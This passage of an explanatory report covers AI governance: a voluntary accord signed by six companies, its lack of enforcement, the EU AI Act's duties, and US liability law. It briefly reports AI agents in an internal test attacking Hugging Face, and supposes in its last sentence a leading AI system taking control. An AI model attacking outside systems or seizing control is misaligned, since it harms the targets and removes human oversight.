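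Checks during training are important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, not serving customers. But the accord depends on the companies' goodwill. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a review by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider AI industry. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

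No Chinese developer signed either, nor did the many companies that adapt other companies' models. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which others could copy. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures might later become law. In early November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* still listed only the six original companies and reported that the accord had created no enforceable federal requirements.

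The European Union's AI Act reaches many more developers because it covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. As adopted in 2024, it requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, its provider must normally also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

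The Act's other duties depend mainly on what a system does. A program that sorts job applicants counts as high-risk even if a small company makes it. An AI assistant that reorders stock for a shopkeeper would usually face few requirements, although its maker may have to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act covers some of the systems that determine q, but it doesn't require every assistant to be loyal to its user. It also exempts military systems and much of the research and testing that companies do before release, so it may not cover an advanced system that a company keeps for its own research.

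American liability law could reach some of the developers that the accord leaves out. According to Baker Botts, a federal task force is considering how to use existing law to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the task force is due to report within 120 days. A company that might have to pay for the damage its assistant causes has a reason to accept a larger alignment tax. Liability would work well for an assistant that loses a baker's savings, but it would do little about a leading system that takes control, because nobody could sue it.
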